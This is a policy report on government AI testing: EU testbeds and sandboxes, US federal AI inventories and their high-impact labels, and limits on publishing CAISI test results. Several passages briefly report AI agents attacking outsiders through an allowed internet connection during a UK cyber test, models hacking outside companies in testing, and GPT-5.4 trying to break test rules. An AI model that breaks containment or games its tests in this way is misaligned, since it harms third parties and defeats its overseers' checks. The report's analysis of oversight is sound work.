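There are four testing and experimentation facilities, each a network of sites. They cover farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. According to the European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities*, any technology provider in Europe can use them to test software or machines, with technical help. They take products at levels 6 to 8 on the usual nine-point scale of technology readiness, from a prototype that works in realistic conditions to a complete system. The maker of a weeding robot, for example, could try it among real crops before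 selling it to farmers.

Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have more than €220 million. Half the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for putting digital technology into use, and the rest from national, regional or other sources, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*. The facilities have sites in 16 of the 27 member states. By the end of 2024 they had supported 311 users, including 53 small or medium-sized companies. Each facility averaged 78 users in the first two years, when some sites were still under construction.

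In 2018 the EU planned to put €1.5 billion into testing facilities, but it had committed only €110.8 million, about 7 per cent of that sum, when the European Court of Auditors (2024) examined them. The regulation behind the fund also allowed for facilities in finance, transport, security and earth monitoring, but the Commission had not invited bids for any of these.

### Europe's regulatory sandboxes

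Britain's financial regulators pioneered regulatory sandboxes in 2016, and the AI Act applies the idea to AI. In an AI sandbox, a company agrees a plan with a national authority, then develops or tests its system under the authority's supervision for a limited time. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

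The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or with other states, but companies can choose whether to take part. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

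Few countries would have met the old date. Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that as of August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox running, with 12 high-risk AI systems in it. Five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still put the number of running sandboxes at one in May 2026, though it may have relied on the same count. A few more could have opened since.

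The amending law also allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU, according to the European Parliament's summary. Small companies, start-ups and slightly larger firms would get priority, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The EU sandbox could help a company whose country is late in setting up its own, if the AI Office supervises the company's system.

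| | Testing and experimentation facilities | Regulatory sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | More than €220 million, half from the Digital Europe Programme | National or other funds |
| Number open | Four, with sites in 16 countries | One in the latest available counts |
| Users | Any technology provider in Europe | AI developers, particularly start-ups and small companies |
| Legal deadline | None | 2 August 2027 for at least one per member state |

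The funding rule in the European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes* probably explains some of the delay. The EU required governments to set up sandboxes but left them to find the money and staff. Governments also had to design their sandboxes before the Commission had finalized the detailed rules, which were still in draft in early 2026. Marcelin warns that authorities with unequal resources may run sandboxes of unequal strictness, and that companies could choose the most lenient.

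### Why testbeds fail

A testbed can have too few users. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names attracting companies as one of the three main challenges for sandboxes, along with capacity and coordination. A start-up may not want to show an unfinished product to the authority that could later fine it, and a large company can pay lawyers instead. A government can meet the new deadline even if no company uses its sandbox.

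Poor publicity can also keep users away. When the European auditors examined the testing facilities, the facilities had no common online catalogue of their services, and companies in countries without a site might not have known they could use them. The Commission has since set up a shared platform called CoordinaTEF.

The number of users is still an incomplete measure of a testbed's value, because a testbed can help people who never use it. In December 2025, Spain's authority published guidelines on complying with the AI Act, based on the first 12 systems in its testbed, and any company can read them. A small testbed that publishes what it learns may be more useful than a busy one that gives private advice.

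Some testbeds differ too much from the places where people will use the AI. Every simulation leaves things out. A simulated power grid, for example, may not include operators who ignore alarms after repeated false ones. Testing in real facilities avoids much of this problem, but it is expensive and slow, and testers can't cause a blackout to see how an agent responds.

Testers can check a simulation by replaying a past event. A utility could simulate last winter's worst storm in the testbed and compare the outcome with its records. If the simulated grid recovers in ten minutes and the real one took six hours, an agent's score on that testbed is a poor guide to how it would perform in the next storm.

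A testbed built for one generation of AI may also be poorly suited to the next. The EU planned its facilities before chatbots became popular. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) reports that the fund's 2025–2027 programme pays for adding generative AI to these facilities.

The end of funding is a more predictable problem. The European facilities started on 1 January 2023 with five years of funding, according to a notice from the Cypriot organisation EOC, so the original funding lasts until the end of 2027. The Digital Europe Programme ends in the same year. Construction took up part of the five years, and the auditors found that the manufacturing facility would be fully operational for only three.

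The delay to the sandboxes makes this worse. The Commission wants the facilities to carry out tests for sandboxes, but a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only five months to use them before their original funding ends. New funding may be hard to find because the EU pays only half, and the Commission acknowledges that public administrations, universities and small companies have struggled to match it.

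The Energy Department's older testbeds are less exposed to this risk. Its laboratories will still need to try out chips even if no one orders them to red-team models, so the machines are likely to survive a change of policy. But red-teaming has to compete with other research for machine time. A government that wants dependable access should reserve a share of that time and pay for the staff who run the tests.

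Finally, a testbed may not be sealed from the outside world. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents that acted against outsiders in its July 2026 cyber test used an internet connection that staff had deliberately allowed. A sandbox that protects the tester's own network does not protect people outside it if the agent can still reach the internet.

The simplest protection is to copy the software an agent needs onto an internal server and block all outside connections by default. Testers can then open individual connections when a test requires them and watch the traffic while the agent works. This makes a hacking test somewhat less realistic, but for most tests the added safety is worth it. When a test needs more realism, testers can build imitations of the websites an agent is likely to visit, which takes more work but lets them see what the agent would have done on the real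 sites.

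## Keeping inventories of AI systems and models

Officials can't send a system to a testbed if they don't know their agency uses it. American civilian agencies therefore publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases, which OMB combines into a single file. The 2025 file gives a reasonable picture of where agencies use AI, but a much weaker one of whether they have tested it. It also can't show every service that depends on a particular model.

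### Who reports, and what goes on the form

For the 2025 inventory, OMB gave all agencies outside defence and intelligence until 22 December to submit their entries and until 28 January 2026 to post them on their websites. An agency that uses no AI must post a notice saying so.

Agencies leave out of their inventories AI in national security systems and AI used for basic or applied research. But they must include research that aims to develop a particular application for the agency, that significantly influences decisions about individuals, or that the agency has agreed to put into operation. Officials can easily disagree about when research starts to aim at an application, and their answers have changed some agencies' totals by hundreds of entries.

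Agencies can report common commercial tools in less detail. OMB lists 20 everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents, writing code and unlocking a phone by face recognition. An agency can certify each of these once, however many of its offices do it, unless the use is high-impact. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) publishes both the individual and consolidated lists, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds estimated numbers of licences. Consolidated reporting avoids a lot of pointless paperwork, but it puts some of the most widely used AI in the least detailed part of the inventory.

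For all other uses, the form has 23 general fields, including the use's purpose, stage, supplier, outputs and data. Nine more fields cover risk management, and agencies have to complete them only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. None of the 32 fields records the model's name or version, or the number of people the system affects.

Agencies can withhold inventory entries from the public on the same grounds as other government records, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. The Department of Justice (2025) said it had leaned towards partial release when it withheld law enforcement details from its 2024 inventory.

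### Deciding which uses are high-impact

Under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and deciding applications for benefits. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The inventory then lists the use as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

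The ministry's housing-benefit chatbot would be on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Having an official check its recommendations would not automatically remove it from the list, because OMB allows a use to be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the ministry could argue that the official reads each file afresh, so the recommendation is not a principal basis for the decision. That would be hard to believe if officials accepted 95 per cent of recommendations in under a minute each. Readers of the inventory couldn't check the acceptance rate, because the form has no field for how often staff overrule a system.

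President Biden's rules were broader, covering AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called the new wording "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden policy, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision at all. Her test would probably be more consistent, but it would also cover many systems that make little difference to anyone.

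The change in wording has had a moderate effect so far. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The matching relied on names, so it missed any use an agency had renamed.

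Offices also apply the test differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not label uses high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) read the test more strictly and kept the label on uses even when their output was not the sole basis. At the Justice Department, one office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, and another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact.

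Across the government, agencies decided that 110 AI uses presumed to be high-impact were not. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS had 46 of these among its active uses in January 2026, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that the tool outputs only standardised address data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions. But the tool's full name includes "Targeting for Enforcement", and a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

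### Mobile Fortify, field by field

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing their faces or scanning their fingerprints. These are the main answers in ICE's January 2026 entry, from an online copy of the DHS data titled *Mobile Fortify*.

| Field | ICE's answer |
|---|---|
| Identifier and stage | DHS-2577, deployed |
| Risk level | High-impact |
| Type and topic | Computer vision, law enforcement |
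| Problem to solve | Confirming identities in the field with limited information |
| Outputs | Possible matches with biographic details, and text from identity documents |
| Start date | 20 May 2025 |
| Supplier | NEC, through CBP |
| Personal information | Yes |
| Demographic variables | None |
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring, training, fail-safe, appeals and feedback | In progress |
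| Potential impacts | To be identified during the impact assessment |

Eight months after officers began using the app, ICE was still working on its "pre-deployment" testing. OMB's rules allowed this at the time because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. The entry shows that ICE had classed the app as high-impact but completed none of the required practices, so before such a deadline the label gives little assurance that safeguards are in place.

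The answer "None" under demographic variables means that the system does not use attributes such as race or age as explicit inputs. A face-matching system without such inputs can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and the entry includes no error rates.

CBP owns and runs the matching models. ICE wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated them, and referred readers to CBP's separate entry. The two entries therefore depend on the same models, but readers have to follow a cross-reference in the text to learn this. Still, ICE's entry disclosed a supplier and a start date for an app that journalists had been the first to report.

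### What the 2025 figures show

OMB's 2025 file contains 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt the list from OMB's data, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* both give these figures. Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted, while AI Analytics and Brookings count 41 that reported uses. The difference may be agencies that had no individual uses to list.

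| Agency | All uses | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
| Energy | 340 | 29 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| All other agencies | 1,480 | 29 |

Veterans Affairs accounts for almost half of the high-impact uses. It treats patients in its own hospitals, so it should have more such uses than Health and Human Services, which mostly funds and regulates care. But the departments' missions alone can't easily explain a ratio of 215 to 2, which is probably due partly to how their officials interpret the definition.

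The total also overstates how much AI is in operation, because agencies marked fewer than three in ten entries as deployed. They listed 1,040 uses as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as in preparation and 314 as retired. The other 338 had no clear stage.

Reported growth in the inventory ranges from 69 to 105 per cent because reports start from different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, but did not yet include the Justice Department. The total later reached 2,133, which is the fairer starting point.

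| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count for 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Later count for 2024 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later count, without NASA and Energy | About 2,036 | 2,846 | About 40% |

NASA's inventory grew from 18 AI uses to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed how it used AI, but had started to report research and development uses that it had previously left out. NASA's 407 additional entries account for 28 per cent of the increase in the government-wide total, which had been 2,133.

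The Energy Department added about 260 uses, another 18 per cent of the increase. It attributed a jump in 2023 to a clarification of what counted as research, and its total fell the following year. The reason for its latest rise is less clear, so the 40 per cent in the last row may leave out some real growth. That 40 per cent also includes some growth that came only from reporting, since nine agencies listed uses for the first time in 2025.

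Older totals are even less reliable as a measure of growth. GAO counted about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies for fiscal 2022, but Brookings found only 710 in the 2023 inventory. Agencies are unlikely to have abandoned 500 uses in a year when chatbots were spreading quickly. NASA had one of the two highest totals in GAO's count but reported 18 uses two years later.

The evidence of growth within individual agencies is better. According to GAO, 84 of the 126 active AI uses in the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) June 2025 inventory had started within the previous three years. A use's start date doesn't depend on when the agency listed it, although an agency may have forgotten some older projects.

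### Missing and faulty entries

GAO's December 2023 audit found that only five of the 20 inventories it examined had complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories.

GAO's web page still shows all 15 of those recommendations as open, but its latest notes on them date from August 2024, before agencies published their next two inventories. By that August, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had sent GAO newer lists that still had gaps, and Transportation had sent one that followed an earlier year's instructions. The page is good evidence that progress was slow in the first eight months, but it is too old to show much about the situation now.

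OMB has since fixed part of the problem by publishing all the agencies' entries together in a more uniform format, so people no longer have to collect dozens of separate files. Participation has also grown, from 21 agencies in 2023 to 41 in 2025 by Brookings' count. The Small Business Administration didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026. Its officials told GAO that, because of missing documents and staff turnover, they couldn't determine why it hadn't published one earlier.

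The entries are still uneven. GAO's audit of the IRS, published in March 2026, found 62 entries with at least one fault. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and almost a tenth had no status or life-cycle stage. The IRS had been checking each entry for quality but suspended the checks in early 2025 after losing staff. Its officials said they would rather have a partial entry than none, which is reasonable if someone later completes it.

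The IRS's inventory did not include the AI that the contractor ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, because the officials responsible did not know that the service used AI. It also omitted several tools that help the agency's criminal investigators gather information online. An IRS procurement official said there were thousands of contract documents that nobody had examined for AI. An agency that builds its inventory by asking staff what AI they use will miss any AI that suppliers haven't told staff about.

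GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what to count. One entry covered an audit-selection system that three groups used for different purposes. GAO thought each use should have its own entry, while the IRS said the uses had a similar goal. GAO's approach is more useful for managing risk, because a model that picks a fair sample for research may be bad at choosing which taxpayers to investigate. Listing the uses separately would also have added two entries to the inventory, even though the IRS had no new AI.

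Agencies don't make all of their AI uses public. Of the IRS's 126 active uses, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. The government-wide file has only 24 entries marked as withheld, according to AI Analytics, but agencies can also remove a use from the public list entirely. Brookings says the inventories also don't account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, brought into agencies.

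AI uses are harder to track from year to year because several agencies, including Health and Human Services and the State Department, published no identifiers for their 2025 entries. OMB's instructions allow agencies to delete the identifier column from the public version. OMB could fix this by removing one sentence from its instructions, since agencies already have to give every use an identifier when they report to OMB.

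### The April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI or safely end that use. Pilots were exempt if they were small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. An official could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

AI Analytics' count, which it rebuilt in August from OMB's file, shows how few uses had every safeguard on record.

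| Practice | Complete or established | In progress | Not applicable | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies had reported completed tests for about 10 per cent of the 445 high-impact uses and completed impact assessments for 8 per cent. These percentages understate compliance, because many of the 445 were still in preparation or on trial and agencies did not have to report this information for them. But Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed uses also lacked some required information. It counted "in progress" as missing, which is fair for a system already in use.

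Both counts probably miss later updates. OMB last changed its file on 14 April, according to Government Executive, and DHS did not post its answers until late July. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that in April VA filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. If VA had completed testing on all 90, the total of 45 could not include them all. The true number of tested uses is therefore probably higher than 45, but no government-wide count appears to include the updates.

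FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived its independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so had no obligation to review it. Agencies evidently had little need for waivers, because they had easier ways to meet the deadline:

- The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact.
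- VA moved four uses from deployed to retired or back into preparation.
- ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its answers on safeguards.
- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending.

Some of these changes may be ones the rule was meant to produce. An agency that can't show that a risky tool is safe should stop using it, and a general office assistant may never have belonged in the high-impact category. The licence-plate reader's new label is more doubtful, because ICE gave no reason for it and it doesn't change what the tool does to drivers.

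The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates either when FedScoop checked in April. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

DHS's July update filled in most of the missing safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, although the January list said the tool was still in preparation. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to publish a justification for each such downgrade, so CBP appears to have broken the rule unless it published one elsewhere.

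Even a completed field is limited evidence of how well a model was tested. An agency without access to a model may test it by sending questions to the service, or by giving the supplier test data and collecting the results. Both methods are legitimate, but the inventory marks both a careful trial on a thousand real cases and a supplier's summary of a short trial with the same tick.

### Lists that start from the model or the system

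Few American mandates require a list of models, and those that come close were written for narrower purposes. The Genesis Mission order (Federal Register, 2025) required the Energy Secretary to identify data and models for scientists to build on. A list of these would not help a benefits agency find out which model its chatbot uses.

The 2026 defence act partly fills the gap left by the inventory's biggest exemption. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to set up a team on assessing AI models. The team must finish a standard assessment framework by June 2027, and the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year and supports a function where a failure or breach could do serious damage.

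The Pentagon will need to list those systems before it can assess them all. But section 1533 requires it only to brief Congress's defence committees, and doesn't provide for a public register. According to Lawfare, section 6602 of the same act makes each intelligence agency track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI it buys or builds. The agencies exempt from the public inventory must therefore still know what AI they use, but the public has to rely on Congress to check that they do.

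China's internet regulator keeps the largest government list of generative AI, which covers services that companies offer to the public. Companies that build an application on a model already on file go through a simpler local registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 applications for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 and 49 more for March and April. That makes 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026.

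Under the Chinese design, an application qualifies for the simpler route because it calls a filed model, so regulators should be able to trace which applications depend on a faulty model. But China built the system to control what reaches the public. A government that copied it to manage its own risks would also need to cover its internal systems, including those that produce no text for the public.

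European registers mostly list systems or algorithms. The EU's AI Act provides for a database where companies register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. Entries on policing, migration and border control go in a non-public section. British central government departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. Municipalities as well as ministries can add entries to the Dutch register, which includes simple rule-based algorithms.

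This last difference matters because OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Such systems can do great harm. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, relied on simple averaging of their income, so an inventory using OMB's definition would have left it out. A country's total also depends heavily on what it counts, so a longer register is not evidence that a government uses more AI or is more open about it.

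### When one model proves faulty

Suppose researchers find that a widely used model gives wrong answers about benefits when people write in Spanish. Officials would need to know which services use that version of the model, which of those deal with Spanish speakers, and whom to call. The American inventory could help with the last two questions, since it describes each use and agencies give OMB a contact address. To answer the first, officials would have to search for the model's name, which would work only if someone had entered it.

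The administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Government Executive found 25 mentions of Anthropic's Claude in the 2025 inventory, mostly at the State Department and Health and Human Services. That count is a minimum, because more than half of the entries have no details of how the system was developed, according to Brookings, and a contractor's product may run on Claude without the agency mentioning it.

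How much readers can learn from an inventory depends on the person filling in the form. One ICE entry names OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model behind a tool for screening job applicants. Another describes a Palantir tool that sorts tips from the public with "commercially available large language models". If GPT-4 turned out to be biased, a reader could identify the hiring tool as affected but would not know whether the tip-sorting tool was too.

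Product names don't reliably identify the underlying model either. Government Executive counted 102 uses that run on some version of Copilot, but Microsoft can change the model inside Copilot. The problem is greatest for ordinary chatbots. OMB's deputy director for management said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Agencies can report much of that use in the consolidated list, as "generating first drafts" or "summarizing", so a fault in one popular model could affect hundreds of thousands of staff while the inventory showed little of the affected use.

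Adding fields for the model's developer, name and version would solve part of this. But a yearly form can't keep up with suppliers that update their models every few weeks, and a public list of exact versions could help attackers choose targets. Agencies could deal with both problems by keeping the model fields in an internal register, linking them to the public entries by identifier, and requiring suppliers by contract to report each change of model. Suppliers may resist, particularly those that switch between models to save money, but a large buyer is in a good position to insist.

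An agency can check at little expense whether its records are good enough by picking a model at random, timing how long staff take to name every service that relies on it, and checking their answer with the suppliers. The IRS officials who did not know that ID.me used AI would have failed this test, but they would have learned about the gap before an audit or an accident revealed it.

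## Publishing the results and using them in decisions

A test result changes a decision only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A developer can fix the model, and officials can decline to buy it or try to delay its release. CAISI has published few results since June 2026, and there is little evidence that its tests have determined whether or when a model was released. There is better evidence that developers fix the flaws government testers find.

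### The halt in June 2026

CAISI's public role began to shrink in May, when the announcement of its three new testing agreements went offline. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by 11 May the link to the announcement led to an error page, and later to CAISI's site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

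President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. A week later, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. The Journal relied on anonymous sources, but the White House statement it quoted did not deny the halt. A national security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats.

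CAISI continued to publish results, however. It finished testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on 8 July and published a summary nine days later (CAISI, 2026). The full 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), rates the model's overall ability as equal to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability as equal to that of one released four months earlier. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed within a week.

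| Date in 2026 | What appeared | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | GLM-5.2 assessment | Test results for a Chinese model |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Kimi K3 assessment, with UK AISI | Test results for a Chinese model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents with AI agents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| Late October | DualChem, published by Scale AI | Benchmark, with results for about 30 models |
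| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

CAISI appears to have published no model assessments since the one on Kimi K3, and in late November its home page still featured GLM-5.2 as its news. On 8 November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the guidance in October.

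It is unclear why officials allowed the two July reports. Both covered Chinese models, and the administration has reason to publicise those models' weaknesses. UK AISI could also presumably have published its own Kimi K3 results anyway. CAISI's main public evaluations over the previous year had also been of Chinese models. It was already keeping most of its information about American models private, so the halt probably reduced what the public learned about them by less than it might seem.

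The stated reason for the halt was also temporary. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework the order required, but regular assessments have not visibly resumed.

### What Congress asked

Senator Ted Budd's June letter was an early Republican objection to the halt. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides to limit access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models. Their letter was more about restrictions on models than about CAISI's reports.

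Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce why CAISI had been "blocked from publishing model assessment reports". The letter also cited the July assessment of Kimi K3, so Khanna knew that the block was not total. Khanna complained more specifically that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to research this and publish "as appropriate".

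Some evidence supports that complaint. In December 2025 CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points, but its key findings on GLM-5.2 cover only capabilities, safeguards and security. CAISI may have stopped measuring this agreement, or measured it and not published the results.

Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. Neither letter seems to have received a public reply, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

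### The case for secrecy

Secrecy keeps tests useful. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test without gaining the skill it is meant to measure. This is a good reason to hide the questions but a weaker one to hide the scores, because scores reveal little about any single question.

Published results can also help attackers. Criminals can learn which model to use from a report that a model will write working exploits. The harm is greatest when a closed model has a flaw that its developer has not yet fixed. It is much smaller for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, because anyone can download and test them, and people who run a model themselves can bypass its safeguards. A company choosing a model gains more from the warning than a determined criminal does.

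The effect of publication on developers' cooperation is harder to judge. CAISI depends on developers to volunteer unreleased models, and a company that expects embarrassing headlines may volunteer fewer. OpenAI lobbied to strengthen CAISI in June, so publication had evidently not deterred the company. But CAISI had mostly been publishing bad news about OpenAI's Chinese competitors, so the lobbying doesn't show how OpenAI would react to bad news about its own models.

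Britain is a slightly better test case. UK AISI has published unflattering findings about named American models, including how often GPT-5.4 tried to break the rules of its tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, but no public evidence links that decision to the institute's publications.

### The case for openness

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. The testers published the token limit they set for Kimi K3, and without it critics could not have argued that the model ran out of tokens before reaching its full ability. If the result had stayed inside government, officials might have treated the estimate as fact.

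Jake Taylor, who set up the centre at NIST and now runs Axiomatic AI, wants safety benchmarks to be public and easy to interpret. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) contrasts an OpenAI system's mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check, with the incidents in which developers' models hacked outside companies during testing. Outsiders have no comparable way to check claims about safety. But a fully public benchmark would soon suffer from the overfitting that Fenkell describes. Testers could publish their methods and some sample questions, keep the other questions hidden, and replace the hidden ones regularly.

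Buyers need the results. Senator Budd's office pointed out that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Few companies could afford to repeat those tests, and a benefits ministry would also struggle to.

Openness also lets people hold officials to account for how they treat companies. Hickok notes that Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Hickok also expects freedom of information requests to yield neither the criteria nor the results. Early experience fits that prediction. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the testing framework and received 132 pages in September, almost wholly redacted. The group's lead counsel on the case argued that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable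 mistakes. The group expected to agree on a schedule for further releases, so later batches could contain more.

### Publishing part of a result

The government can often separate the useful part of a result from the dangerous part. The five senators, for example, asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex. An unclassified summary of a model test could give the version tested, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the scores with their uncertainty, and what the testers left out. The annex could hold the questions, the successful attacks and anything drawn from intelligence.

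The UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 shows that evaluators can publish results on a sensitive subject. It reports the length of the simulated attack, the token limit and the number of successes without explaining how to carry out the attack.

Testers who find a flaw in a closed model can tell the developer first and publish after the repair. They need to set a publication deadline, or the developer could delay publication by delaying the repair. If results must stay secret, Congress could give GAO auditors with security clearances access to the full record. This wouldn't help buyers, but it would let someone outside the testing agency check whether the agency treats companies consistently.

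UK AISI already combines several of these methods. Under its own name, it publishes test methods, research on groups of models and accounts of its own failures. Some of its findings on unreleased models reach the public through system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These cards come out on launch day, but the developer decides what they include, so readers can't tell how many flaws the institute found.

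British testers also reach decision-makers privately. According to Transformer, UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director. These links probably help officials act on results quickly, but they give outsiders little to examine.

### Testing what the government buys

Results can have a more direct effect on purchasing, because an agency can buy a different product if one tests poorly. On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA) test models for USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for methods to test performance and security on federal staff's actual work, guidelines for testing before deployment, and tools for measuring performance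 afterwards.

The agreement lets a small centre help many agencies, most of which could not hire their own evaluators. CAISI supplies methods, but GSA and its customers still decide what to buy. GSA did not tell FedScoop what its scoring guide would look like or whether it would publish its assessments (*GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*). If GSA keeps them private, a city government considering the same chatbot will have to evaluate it from scratch.

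Around the same time, GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI it buys. Tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. For systems under contract, the clause would solve the access problem CAISI faces with unreleased models, because suppliers would have agreed to testing as a condition of sale. However, companies can't prepare for tests on factors the government may choose later, and "ideological content" leaves a lot of room for political judgement.

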